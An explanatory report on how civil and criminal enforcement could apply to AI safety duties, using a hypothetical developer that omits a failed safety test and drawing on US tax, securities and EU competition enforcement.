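# Civil and criminal enforcement of AI safety obligations

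## What civil and criminal enforcement can each do

Governments enforce rules for companies on two tracks. On the civil track, a regulator or government lawyer seeks an order, a settlement or a money penalty for a breach. On the criminal track, investigators and prosecutors seek a conviction, which can mean prison for individuals and fines for companies. A law that requires AI developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents can rely on either track, and one that allows both for breaches of the same duties has a two-track design. AI safety statutes are recent, so most of what lawyers know about how the tracks work and interfere with each other comes from older fields such as tax, competition and securities law.

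To illustrate the differences, suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) must send a regulator a report of its safety tests before releasing a new model. The model fails one test, which checks whether it will help a user break into a computer network. A manager deletes the result from the draft, and the company files the report without it. Fixing the fault first would have delayed the release and cost the company $50 million.

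### The missing test on the civil track

The civil track usually starts with a compliance review, a regulator's routine or triggered check on whether a company meets its duties. Suppose the reviewer notices that the developer's test plan lists twelve tests but its report covers only eleven, and she asks for the twelfth. If the company stalls, the regulator can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand for documents or testimony, without first proving suspicion of a crime to a judge. If the company still refuses, a US agency may have to go to court. In a tax investigation that the Department of Justice described in a brief, an agent issued three summonses to the president of two Florida companies, the president refused to appear, and the government had to ask a district court to enforce them. Some regulators can also enter a company's premises without notice to examine and copy records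 (a "dawn raid").

The statute and, in the United States, the Constitution determine who decides whether the developer broke the law. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings. Two years later the Court upheld penalty orders by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as the Congressional Research Service explained in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The outcomes differed because of what happens if the company does not pay. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the SEC's penalties took effect at once, whereas the FCC can collect only after a new trial in which its own findings of fact carry no weight. The same distinction would probably apply to an American AI regulator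 with power to issue fines.

In a civil trial, the government has to show that its version is more likely true than not. This standard, called the preponderance of the evidence, is the default in American civil litigation, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime pay case. For the missing test, the government might have to prove only that the duty covered the result and that the report left it out. A prosecutor must also prove a fault element, which is a state of mind (intent, knowledge or recklessness). Many civil duties have no fault element, so the regulator may never need to learn why the manager deleted the line.

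A civil case might end in an order to file a corrected report, a settlement with promises about future testing, or a money penalty. Some regulators can also recover the profit from a violation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the SEC can recover illegal gains without proving that victims lost money, in a case where the agency sought $4.1 million, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). A similar remedy would suit AI safety reports, because omitting a test result may have earned the developer $50 million without yet harming anyone.

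### The missing test on the criminal track

A prosecutor must meet a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and must meet it for the fault element too. Here the manager's deletion of the line has at least three possible explanations: he made a mistake, he thought the test was badly designed and its result meaningless, or he wanted to hide a failure. The first two are defences under a statute that punishes only knowing concealment. In *No Soul to Damn*, an article on how to punish corporations, Coffee (1981) described this as a general difficulty with safety and environmental offences. These offences depend on questions of judgement, so the people involved can rationalise what they do without admitting to themselves that it is illegal. Price-fixing is easier to prosecute in this respect because a secret agreement between competitors, once discovered, has few innocent explanations.

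Prosecutors do have stronger means of getting evidence. If they can show a judge grounds for suspicion, they can get a search warrant, which lets investigators enter premises and seize evidence. Investigators can then take the manager's laptop and messages, which are likely to hold evidence of his state of mind. Under a subpoena, the company's own lawyers search the files and hand over what they think the demand covers. American prosecutors can also use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that sits in secret and can demand documents and testimony.

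A company cannot always tell whether an investigation is civil or criminal. Dickinson Wright's client alert *Department of Justice use of Parallel Proceedings* lists the forms that the law firm says a first contact may take: a visit from an agent, a call from a federal prosecutor, a civil investigative demand, an administrative subpoena or a grand jury subpoena. Of these, only a grand jury subpoena clearly indicates a criminal case.

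| | Civil track | Criminal track |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The regulator, subject to the courts, or a court from the start | A court, often with a jury |
| What the government must prove | The report omitted a required result; often no fault element | The omission and a fault element |
| Standard of proof in the US | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Main ways to get evidence | Request, administrative subpoena, sometimes unannounced inspection | Search warrant, grand jury subpoena |
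| What can follow | Corrective order, settlement, money penalty, loss of profits | Conviction, criminal fine, prison for individuals |

### Who may refuse to answer

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a person from having to give evidence against himself. Companies have no such protection in federal law. A Department of Justice brief (2019) quoted a district court's statement that the privilege is "a personal one enjoyed only by natural individuals." Even an employee who keeps a company's records may not refuse to hand them over on the ground that doing so would incriminate him personally. The US Supreme Court held this in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) and applied the rule regardless of the company's size.

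The manager can invoke his privilege against self-incrimination and decline to explain why he deleted the result, but the developer must still produce the test log, the draft report and the messages about both. The privilege also covers questions in a civil case if his answers could help to convict him later. Once employees fear prosecution, the people who know best what went wrong with the model may stop talking, even to a regulator that only wants to find out what happened.

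EU law gives companies a little more protection. In two competition cases, *Orkem* and *Solvay*, the European Court of Justice (1989) rejected a general right for companies not to give evidence against themselves, but held that the European Commission, which investigates cartels, may not compel answers that might amount to admitting the infringement. According to the summary in *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, Orkem could refuse to give particulars of every step "envisaged or adopted to support such price initiatives", because any answer would concede that it had joined in price-fixing. Companies still have to hand over documents and answer factual questions. An EU court confirmed this limit in a 2001 judgment published by BAILII, reasoning that an absolute right of silence would go further than the rights of the defence require. If courts applied this rule to AI, a regulator could demand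 every result from the developer's March tests but could not make the company answer "why did you conceal the failure?"

### Three ways to combine the tracks

The simplest way to combine civil and criminal enforcement is in sequence. The regulator investigates first and, if it finds signs of a crime, formally passes the matter to criminal investigators or prosecutors, a step called a criminal referral. Much depends on what triggers the referral. The National Law Review describes a US enforcement policy under which a civil matter warrants criminal review if it involves falsified data, concealed evidence or other deception, or if the non-compliance is chronic. The deleted test result would qualify as deception once the reviewer saw the earlier draft.

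A criminal case can also lead to a civil one. Under the Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, prosecutors who drop a case against an individual because of doubts about intent or the burden of proof should confer with their civil colleagues, who then assess whether a civil claim would succeed on the same facts. If prosecutors dropped a case against the manager for knowing concealment, the government could still bring a civil case over an incomplete report.

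The government can also run civil and criminal investigations at once, which lawyers call parallel proceedings. Some American offices also use the term for successive cases. The Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, and Administrative Tax Proceedings*, an archived manual, gives three reasons for doing so: to punish wrongdoers, recover as much money as possible and stop ongoing conduct. The last reason matters a great deal when the untested or unsafe product is already on sale, because a criminal case may take years and the regulator needs the model fixed right away.

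Running civil and criminal investigations together tempts officials to use the easier civil powers to build the criminal case. Some legal systems therefore have a firewall, a rule that limits the passing of evidence or staff between civil and criminal investigators. American policy generally favours sharing. The Department of Justice tells its lawyers to consider every kind of remedy from the moment a case arrives, and to consider tools other than grand jury subpoenas, because secrecy rules restrict who may see what a grand jury collects. It also warns them not to abuse civil process, and US courts have set their own limits on this. Under an attorney general's office policy reproduced by Open Casebook, civil staff need not warn anyone that a criminal case may follow, but they may not create the false impression that only civil consequences are possible. A developer's lawyer who reads that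 policy will therefore advise caution in every interview.

In the remaining arrangement, separate authorities act independently, each under its own statute. An AI regulator might pursue the incomplete report while a securities regulator asks whether the company misled investors about the model and a prosecutor in another country opens a separate case. Nobody is in charge of all the cases, and one authority's decision to close its file does not bind the others. This gives the public some protection against a lax regulator, but the company may pay several times for one act. The Department of Justice asks its lawyers to take account, "as appropriate", of fines that a company has paid to other authorities, including foreign ones, for the same misconduct. That instruction does not restrain the other authorities.

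### The enforcement pyramid

Having both civil and criminal enforcement leaves open how often to use each. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) answered with a pyramid of enforcement measures that regulators still argue about. Regulators do most of their work at the wide base, where they try persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose civil money penalties, then bring a criminal prosecution. Above prosecution come temporary suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite offered these layers as one example and expected them to differ between industries. An AI law without licences, for instance, would lack the top two.

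They argue that having many layers of sanctions makes a regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not accept such a penalty for a minor offence. The station knows this and can ignore the regulator. For a similar reason, juries may refuse to convict when they find the mandatory sentence excessive. With a ladder of sanctions, the regulator can respond to each refusal with a penalty that people will accept as fair. The ladder also removes the incentive to stall. A company that expects to bargain over compliance has good reason to wait for a better deal, unless waiting makes the penalty worse.

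Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that a taller pyramid leads to gentler regulation. If the worst sanction is severe enough, companies settle matters near the base and the regulator rarely has to climb. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Braithwaite (2007) likewise argued that taxpayers generally comply with persuasion and education, aware that coercion is available. The early evidence was thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may be timid.

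They also argued for starting with persuasion because friendly inspectors gather information they may later need to punish a company, while inspectors who act like police officers learn little. Braithwaite had watched coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask him to insist on the repair. This is particularly relevant to AI companies, whose safety staff could similarly need an inspector's help to get a failed test addressed.

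The pyramid handles deliberate concealment less well. If a regulator responds to a falsified report with persuasion, the company can try concealment once without being punished, which is presumably why the screening policy described earlier sends falsified data straight to criminal review. Escalation also can't begin until someone notices the breach, such as a missing test. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, asked what the pyramid and similar theories offer regulators who struggle to detect breaches and deploy inspectors.

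### The deterrence condition

Detection is at the centre of the economic theory of enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from the alternatives. Write *g* for the gain from the breach, *p* for the probability that the government detects and punishes it, and *f* for the penalty. The penalty deters the breach when

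*p* × *f* > *g*.

For the imagined developer, *g* is $50 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $50 million divided by 0.2, which is $250 million. A fine equal to the gain would achieve little, even if it looked fair, because its expected cost would be $10 million, leaving the company $40 million ahead on average. The threshold falls to $125 million if the chance of detection is 40%, and rises to $1 billion if it is 5%.

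This simple version assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome. A smaller penalty will deter a company that dislikes risk, but a company that likes risk needs a larger one. Becker showed that for offenders who prefer risk, raising the probability of punishment deters them more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. A rival formula in economics sets the fine at the harm caused divided by the chance of detection, so that a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. This formula is hard to apply to a missing safety test because nobody knows at the time of filing whether the harm will be zero or enormous.

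A government cannot rely on few inspectors and very large fines to deter companies, because a fine cannot usefully exceed what a company can pay. Becker's condition seems to favour that combination, since inspectors cost money and a fine only transfers it. Coffee described the problem in a 1981 article and called it the deterrence trap. He imagined a corporation worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% risk of detection. The necessary fine is $12.5 million, but the corporation would fear it no more than a $10 million fine, because either would take everything. If the AI developer were a start-up worth $100 million, no fine could deter the omission unless the chance of detection were above 50%. A giant technology company could easily pay $250 million, but the statute may cap the fine well below that. Judges may also be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine, since it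 would hurt shareholders and others who had no part in the offence.

The same trap does not arise with individuals, because the state can threaten them with prison when they cannot pay a larger fine. That is one argument for personal liability. Coffee added another, based on his view that most corporate crime happened at lower and middle levels, among people under pressure to meet targets set above them. A manager might face a 50% chance of dismissal if he misses his target and a 40% chance that the authorities will catch the company if he cheats. Cheating may then be in his interest even if it is a bad bet for the company. Coffee cited the case of Ford, whose engineers tampered with cars undergoing federal emissions tests. Ford paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties for a scheme that Coffee doubted senior management would have approved.

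Some economists reply that a company facing a large enough fine will police its own staff. Coffee answered that employees can hide misconduct from the company as well as from the state, and that a company caught in the deterrence trap has too little reason to look for it. Even so, he did not want prosecutors to ignore the company. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) still held that corporate criminal liability could play a critical part in deterrence, but judged that "today it largely fails". He blamed agreements that let companies avoid conviction and generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that had not worked.

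Prosecuting the manager alone would be hard, because he can refuse to answer questions and the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew what he was leaving out. In 1981, Coffee advised prosecuting both the manager and the company, often on the same evidence and at the same trial, because each defendant then has a reason to give evidence against the other.

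## United States tax audits and the referral to criminal investigators

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has published detailed instructions for turning an audit into a criminal case. Auditors handle civil matters, while special agents in a separate branch, IRS Criminal Investigation, investigate tax crimes. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A case that starts as an audit therefore usually needs two referrals to reach a criminal court, one within the IRS and one from the IRS to the Justice Department. The IRS can demand documents on its own authority until it makes the second referral.

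Suppose an auditor examines a company that left $5 million of income off its return and so underpaid its tax by about $1 million.

### From the audit to the special agents

The auditor can ask for invoices and bank statements. If the company refuses, she can issue a summons, the tax version of an administrative subpoena. To have a court enforce it, the IRS must show under *United States v. Powell* (1964) that it has a legitimate purpose, that the records may be relevant, that it does not already have them, and that it followed its own procedures. In its manual on summonses, the Justice Department (2014) adds the condition that no referral to the department is in effect.

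If the company misread a rule, the auditor corrects the bill and may add a penalty. If she instead finds two versions of the same invoices with different totals, she must tell her manager as early as possible, according to *Criminal Referrals* (2023), a chapter of the IRS staff manual. If the manager agrees that the signs point to fraud, they contact a fraud enforcement advisor, a specialist who also works on the civil side. The advisor helps them judge whether they have "firm indications" of fraud, meaning deliberate acts such as falsifying invoices. Meanwhile, the audit continues with all its civil powers, even though the auditor now suspects a crime and the company may think that only money is at stake.

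Once the auditor has firm indications of fraud and the case meets the criteria for prosecution, she must suspend the audit without telling the company why. If the company's accountant asks whether she is considering a fraud referral, she may decline to answer or say that the rules require a referral whenever firm indications are present. She may not give a false or deceitful answer. An experienced tax lawyer can often guess why the auditor has gone silent.

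The auditor then fills in a referral form, Form 2797, describing the evidence of fraud, the company's explanation, the estimated tax at stake and the method she used to verify income. Her manager, the fraud advisor and the advisor's own manager must each approve the form before it goes to Criminal Investigation, so an auditor cannot start a criminal case alone.

A special agent has 10 working days to set up a meeting with the auditor, the advisor and the managers on both sides. They review the evidence and consider how flagrant the conduct was and whether a prosecution would deter others. They also discuss the taxpayer's age, health and education. Another factor is whether the IRS has already tried to settle the civil dispute, presumably because a defence lawyer could then argue that the IRS had forgiven the conduct. The same people meet again within 30 working days of the referral to discuss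 the decision, unless the field territory manager agrees in writing to extend the deadline.

If Criminal Investigation declines the case, it must explain why in a memorandum, and the auditor resumes the audit. She can refer the company again if she finds new evidence of fraud. If Criminal Investigation accepts, the criminal case takes priority. For instance, when the company files a corrected return, the special agent decides whether the IRS may bill the extra tax immediately or must wait because a bill could harm the prosecution. A tax authority can usually wait for its money and collect interest on it. If an AI regulator similarly suspended its review, an unsafe model might stay in use for months, so an AI statute would have to let safety orders continue during a criminal investigation.

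The IRS also allows an auditor to join the special agent's investigation and requires the two sides to meet every quarter. Japan's competition authority, by contrast, keeps separate teams for civil and criminal work. At the top of the IRS, the two kinds of work may be even more closely joined. A Justice Department release, reposted by STL.News as *DOJ's Fraud Division, IRS, and IRS-CI Expose More than $490M* (2026), lists Jarod Koopman as both Chief of IRS Criminal Investigation and Chief Tax Compliance Officer.

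### Summonses, searches and the grand jury

Special agents can still use summonses after the internal referral. In 1982 Congress amended the tax code to let the IRS summon records for inquiries into tax crimes as well as tax debts. A year later, in *Kistner v. United States*, a taxpayer in Oregon produced affidavits that an IRS agent had told others a criminal case was expected. The court said that his objection might have succeeded under the old law, but that the new law covered criminal inquiries too.

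Special agents can also ask a judge for a search warrant. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Case Procedures*, part of its rulebook for prosecutors, explains why such searches are difficult in tax cases. Agents seize ordinary business records, many of them confidential, rather than items that are illegal to own, such as drugs. The warrant must name the items they may seize, which is harder when the evidence looks like the other records. A search of an AI developer would raise the same problem, since a record of a concealed test would be stored among thousands of legitimate ones.

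At the end of the investigation, the special agent writes a report recommending for or against prosecution. The IRS's *Processing Completed Criminal Investigation Reports* (2026) gives an internal reviewer 10 working days to check a recommendation to prosecute, and IRS lawyers 45 calendar days for a simple case or 60 for a complex one. The IRS then normally offers the taxpayer a conference, unless a grand jury is already investigating. At the conference, officials remind the taxpayer of his right not to incriminate himself. They also outline the allegations, which he can answer. The head of the field office decides whether to refer the case to the Justice Department.

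Section 7602(d) of the *Internal Revenue Code* bars the IRS from issuing a summons about a person, or going to court to enforce one, while a "Justice Department referral" is in effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the referral takes effect when the IRS signs the document that recommends prosecution or a grand jury investigation. The bar covers only the same tax and the same period, so the IRS can still demand the company's records for a different year.

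From then on, prosecutors can collect documents through a grand jury. They can use the auditor's findings, but the auditor generally cannot use grand jury material. The Justice Department explains that its lawyers may not give such material to the IRS for an audit. A court can allow disclosure for some judicial proceedings if the government shows a "particularized need", but in *United States v. Baggot* (1983) the Supreme Court held that a civil tax audit does not qualify.

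| Stage | Who leads | What the government can use |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, including early signs of fraud | Auditor | Summons, with court enforcement |
| Audit suspended, referral under review | Criminal Investigation decides | Auditor pauses her work |
| Criminal investigation inside the IRS | Special agent | Summons; search warrant from a judge |
| Justice Department referral in effect | Prosecutors | Grand jury subpoena and search warrant; no new IRS summons for the same tax and period |
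| Referral over | Auditor | Summons again; tax, interest and civil penalties |

### Who approves prosecutions and searches since 2025

For decades the Justice Department's Tax Division had to approve nearly every federal tax prosecution. Central approval kept standards similar across the country and let defence lawyers argue against weak cases before charges were filed. The department abolished the division in late 2025. Under the rule that KPMG (2025) summarised, the Civil Division took over civil tax litigation on 9 December and the Criminal Division took over prosecutions.

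In April 2026 the Justice Department moved its criminal tax lawyers again, to a new National Fraud Enforcement Division. *Establishing the National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026) added the change to the department's regulations, effective 24 August. The head of the division now supervises all criminal tax proceedings and can seek related injunctions and penalties.

It is less clear who must approve each prosecution. The IRS stated in instructions issued before the second move that the Justice Department's Tax Section authorises tax prosecutions, and that a US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, needs the section's permission to drop a case it has approved. The Tax Section still exists inside the Fraud Division. But *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Takes Over Federal Criminal Tax Prosecutions* (2026), an article for potential clients by the law firm Klasing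 & Associates, points out that the August rule does not settle whether prosecutions still need central approval. According to the firm, the department has not replaced the directive that required that approval. The July 2026 version of the prosecutors' rulebook still named the abolished Tax Division.

That rulebook lets US attorneys approve most applications for warrants to search a suspect's premises. They needed the Tax Division's written approval if the suspect was, for example, a lawyer, doctor, journalist or charity official, and for most searches of premises belonging to someone who was not a suspect. The Tax Section presumably makes those decisions now.

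### Civil penalties after the criminal case

When the criminal case ends or prosecutors decline it, the referral lapses and the IRS can again issue summonses and resume its civil work. *A Summons to Collect a Tax Penalty Is Proper*, an article by the New York law firm Patterson Belknap, describes a taxpayer named Haber who tried to block a summons by arguing that a referral was still in effect. A federal appeals court rejected Haber's argument after the government produced a letter from the US attorney stating that his office and the IRS had closed their criminal investigations.

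For the imagined company, the penalty for negligence would be 20% of the unpaid tax, or $200,000, and the penalty for civil fraud would be 75%, or $750,000. The IRS must prove fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A taxpayer acquitted of tax evasion can still owe the civil fraud penalty. In *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), the Supreme Court let the government collect it from a banker whom a jury had acquitted, because the penalty was a civil remedy and the standard of proof was lower.

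Even the 75% penalty is a weak deterrent under the condition in the previous section. If caught, the company pays the $1 million it owed plus $750,000. Leaving interest aside, cheating is profitable on average unless the chance of detection and punishment exceeds 57% (1 divided by 1.75). That helps explain why the Justice Department tells prosecutors that recommending prison is almost always right in a criminal tax case. The department quotes the federal sentencing guidelines, which make deterrence a primary aim in part because there are few tax prosecutions relative to the number of violations.

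### What the courts allow

The leading Supreme Court case on parallel proceedings, *United States v. Kordel* (1970), involved food supplements. The Food and Drug Administration suspected Detroit Vital Foods of selling misbranded products, and the government asked a court to seize the products. In that civil case, the government sent the company written questions, then notified the company and two of its officers that it was considering criminal charges. The company asked the court to postpone the questions, the court refused, and one of the officers answered them. A jury later convicted both officers.

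An appeals court threw out the convictions, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The officer could have invoked his privilege against self-incrimination, and the company could have appointed someone else to answer. The justices stressed that the government had not brought the civil case solely to obtain evidence for a prosecution, and that it had told the defendants it was contemplating one. Lower courts have relied on those two qualifications ever since.

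In *United States v. Tweel* (1977), an IRS auditor asked Nicholas Tweel's accountant for records. The accountant asked whether a special agent was involved, because that would show whether the inquiry was criminal. The auditor said no, which was literally true, but he was conducting the audit at the request of the Justice Department's organised crime section. The accountant then handed over the records, and prosecutors used the auditor's copies to convict Tweel. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction. It held that the government had obtained consent by deceit, which made the copying an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The court accepted that officials may often stay silent, but said they may not do so when leaving a question unanswered would be intentionally misleading. The IRS's present rule against deceitful answers is consistent with that decision.

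In *United States v. LaSalle National Bank* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether the IRS may use a civil power when the agent wants only criminal evidence. A special agent investigating a taxpayer, John Gattuso, summoned records of his property holdings from the bank. The lower courts refused to enforce the summonses because they found that the agent was looking solely for evidence of crime. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It reasoned that civil and criminal tax fraud overlap and that other officials would review the agent's conclusions, so his personal motive was not decisive. The test was whether the IRS as an institution had abandoned any civil purpose. The Court also held that the IRS must issue its summonses before it recommends prosecution, so that prosecutors cannot use them to gain more evidence than criminal procedure allows.

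A taxpayer could hardly find out what the IRS as an institution intended, and inquiring into that intent delayed investigations. The 1982 amendments replaced the inquiry with the cut-off in section 7602(d). The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (1985) called this a "bright line" test and refused to quash two summonses even though the IRS had since referred the taxpayer to the Justice Department. The new rule is easier to apply, but it gives the IRS a reason to delay the referral until it has collected everything it wants.

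*United States v. Stringer* (2008) shows how much discretion officials have where no such cut-off exists. The SEC was investigating accounting at FLIR Systems, a thermal imaging company, when federal prosecutors opened their own investigation. The prosecutors stayed in the background while the SEC collected evidence and passed it to them. The SEC gave witnesses a standard form warning that it might share their evidence with prosecutors. When one executive's lawyer asked whether the SEC was working with a particular US attorney's office, the SEC's staff lawyer declined to answer and suggested asking the prosecutors. The staff lawyer had also asked court reporters not to mention the prosecutor in front of defence lawyers.

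The trial judge found this deceitful and dismissed the charges. The Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed, because the SEC had started a genuine civil investigation of its own, it had warned the executives in writing, and nobody had lied to them. The executives could have refused to answer the SEC's questions.

These decisions usually allow civil regulators to share evidence with prosecutors, even when the prosecutors do not disclose their involvement. The government may not deceive people about the criminal purpose of an inquiry, and it may not run a civil inquiry solely to build a prosecution. Officials in both Tweel and Stringer preferred that the defence not know about the prosecutors, but Tweel's accountant received a misleading answer, while the FLIR executives received a written warning and a refusal to answer. An American AI regulator could reduce the risk of a court excluding its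 evidence by giving developers a similar warning at the start of every review.

The ban on inquiries that serve solely to build a prosecution is harder to enforce, because an agency can nearly always point to some civil purpose and the defendant may not see the internal messages that would disprove it. Section 7602(d) avoids that dispute, but only for tax summonses. An AI statute would need its own cut-off if lawmakers wanted the same protection.

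### How few audits change track

The IRS closed about 500,000 audits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its annual statistics, and its special agents opened about 2,700 investigations. Even if every investigation had begun as an audit, fewer than 1% of audits would have led to one. The true share is lower because special agents also get cases from other agencies, private informants and their own research, including some that involve money laundering or other financial crimes. Criminal Investigation reports a conviction rate of around 90%, partly because the reviews described above remove weak cases before they reach court.

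Federal prosecutors charged 27% fewer people with tax offences in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, according to a Reuters count reported by Leddy in *DOJ Criminal Tax Section Moves Again*. A former head of the Tax Division's appeals section said that about 30% of the staff left during the 2025 reorganisation. Dave Hubbert, who once led the division, feared that the new Fraud Division would concentrate on theft from government programmes and let corporations and wealthy people cheat on their taxes.

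The Fraud Division denies that it is neglecting tax. *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (McDonald, 2026), a memorandum to staff, named tax as one of the division's five priorities. In October the division announced the results of a six-week "surge" against 76 defendants, whose alleged and proven crimes it linked to an intended loss of more than $490 million. STL.News reported that only 31 of the defendants faced new charges. The other 45 were in trials, guilty pleas and sentencings, so the total is weak evidence of whether the number of new cases is recovering.

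The division may also change where tax cases come from. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Signals an Aggressive New Approach to Fraud Prosecutions*, an October 2026 directive requires the division's prosecutors to check every fraud case for tax offences and to invite IRS special agents to look at the matter if tax charges would help. More companies could then face a criminal tax investigation without ever having been audited.

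### The 2025 order on overcriminalisation

Congress often makes it a crime to break rules that an agency will write later, and some of these offences have no fault element. Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which President Trump signed in May 2025, discourages prosecutors from charging people with these offences, especially people who did not know what the rule required. Agencies that write new rules with criminal penalties must now describe the prohibited conduct, the statute behind it and the fault element. The Justice Department noted this requirement when it set up the Fraud Division.

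The order also required agencies to publish guidance on when they would refer suspected breaches of regulations to the Justice Department. Agencies were to consider four factors: the harm or risk of harm, the potential gain to the suspect, whether the suspect had specialised knowledge or a licence in the field, and any evidence that the suspect knew the conduct was unlawful. The SEC published such a policy in June 2025.

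Most of these factors would favour referring the AI developer that left a failed test out of its report. The company gained $50 million by avoiding a delay, it has specialised knowledge, and a risk of harm counts under the order even if nobody has yet been harmed. Referral would also depend on what the manager knew when he deleted the result. The order changes less for tax, because the main tax crimes are in statutes and already require wilfulness. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court defined wilfulness as the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, and held that even an unreasonable misunderstanding of the law can be a defence.

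Defenders of the order can point out that federal regulations run to more than 175,000 pages. Nobody has a complete count of the crimes they contain, so a small business may commit one without knowing it exists. This concern predates the order and is not limited to one party. In *Without Intent* (2010), the conservative Heritage Foundation and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers examined non-violent offences proposed in one Congress and found that more than half lacked an adequate fault element.

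The argument against the order is that these offences exist partly because intent is hard to prove inside a large company. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the contamination, because he had the authority to prevent or correct it. The threat of such a prosecution gives senior managers a reason to find out about hazards, and that reason is weaker if agencies refer only people who demonstrably knew about a breach.

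## Competition law, with searches that need no crime

Tax investigators in the United States need a judge's warrant and grounds to suspect a crime before they can search a company's offices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect offices with neither. It enforces the EU's competition rules, chiefly against cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. It cannot prosecute anyone. Japan's competition authority can inspect without a warrant in administrative cases and search with one in criminal cases, but it must keep the two kinds of case separate.

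### How the European Commission inspects a company

The European Commission's powers come from *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002). The mildest is the power to request information under Article 18. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it does answer, the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Commission issues a formal decision instead, the company must answer fully and on time. Article 19 also allows the Commission to interview people who agree to it.

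Under Article 20, Commission officials can arrive unannounced at business premises. They may examine records in any form, take copies, seal rooms overnight and ask staff to explain what they find. The Commission orders the inspection in a decision that states its subject and purpose. It needs no court approval if the company lets the officials in. If the company resists, the national police can help, but some countries require a court to approve that. The national court checks that the decision is genuine and that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive. It may not demand the Commission's file, and only the EU courts can rule on whether the inspection was necessary.

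Private homes have more protection. Article 21 requires a reasonable suspicion that someone keeps business records there that could prove a serious violation, and a national court must authorise the entry beforehand. Inside a home, officials can read and copy records but cannot seal rooms or ask for explanations.

The Commission still needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of competition law. In 2023 the European Court of Justice annulled the decisions behind inspections of two French supermarket groups, Casino and Intermarché, because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicions. The companies had waited six years for that ruling. In a 2015 case about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the same court accepted that the Commission did not need a warrant because judges could review the inspection afterwards. But it annulled the two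 inspections that followed the first, because the Commission had briefed its officials before the first inspection about a suspicion outside that inspection's stated subject.

An AI regulator with these powers could visit the imagined developer once the reviewer noticed that the twelfth test was missing. Its officials could copy the test log and the earlier draft of the report without accusing anyone of a crime. They could not use the visit to look for, say, breaches of employment law.

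Article 23 sets two ceilings on fines. A company that obstructs an inspection or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its total turnover in the previous business year, and one that breaks the competition rules can be fined up to 10%. Under the same article, decisions imposing these fines "shall not be of a criminal law nature". For a developer with a turnover of $5 billion, the ceilings would be $50 million and $500 million. They would be far lower for a start-up that is worth billions but has hardly any sales, so an AI law that copied them would also need a minimum figure.

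### A broken seal and deleted messages

In May 2006 Commission officials inspected the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company. In the evening they locked the collected documents in a room and put an adhesive seal across the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which is designed to appear when someone peels the seal off. E.ON offered several innocent explanations, including a cleaning product and vibrations. The Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008 without showing that anyone had entered the room or taken a document. The EU courts upheld the fine, with the final ruling in 2012. A seal is only useful if breaking it is an offence in itself, because the Commission may have no complete list of what was in the room.

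In the second case, officials inspected companies that make fragrances for consumer products in March 2023 and asked to see some employees' phones at International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). They found that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*. The employee already knew about the inspection when deleting them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Fine a warning on 'dawn raid' data deletions* (2024). The Commission halved the fine because IFF admitted the facts and cooperated. The final €15.9 million was about 0.15% of the company's annual sales, well below the ceiling. The Commission had punished obstruction before, but never in a case centred on deleted social media messages, according to the law firm Steptoe's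 *High Cost of Obstruction and Benefits of Cooperation*.

A 1% ceiling on obstruction fines may be too low, because a company that expects a much larger cartel fine, of up to 10% of turnover, might rationally destroy the evidence and risk the smaller penalty. The Commission therefore treats obstruction as a reason to increase the cartel fine. In 2007 it added 30% to Sony's fine in the professional videotape case because one employee had refused to answer questions during the inspection and another had shredded documents. It can do this only if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel. The developer with $5 billion in turnover would face a maximum obstruction fine of $50 million, the same amount it gained by leaving out the failed test.

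### Japan's two investigations

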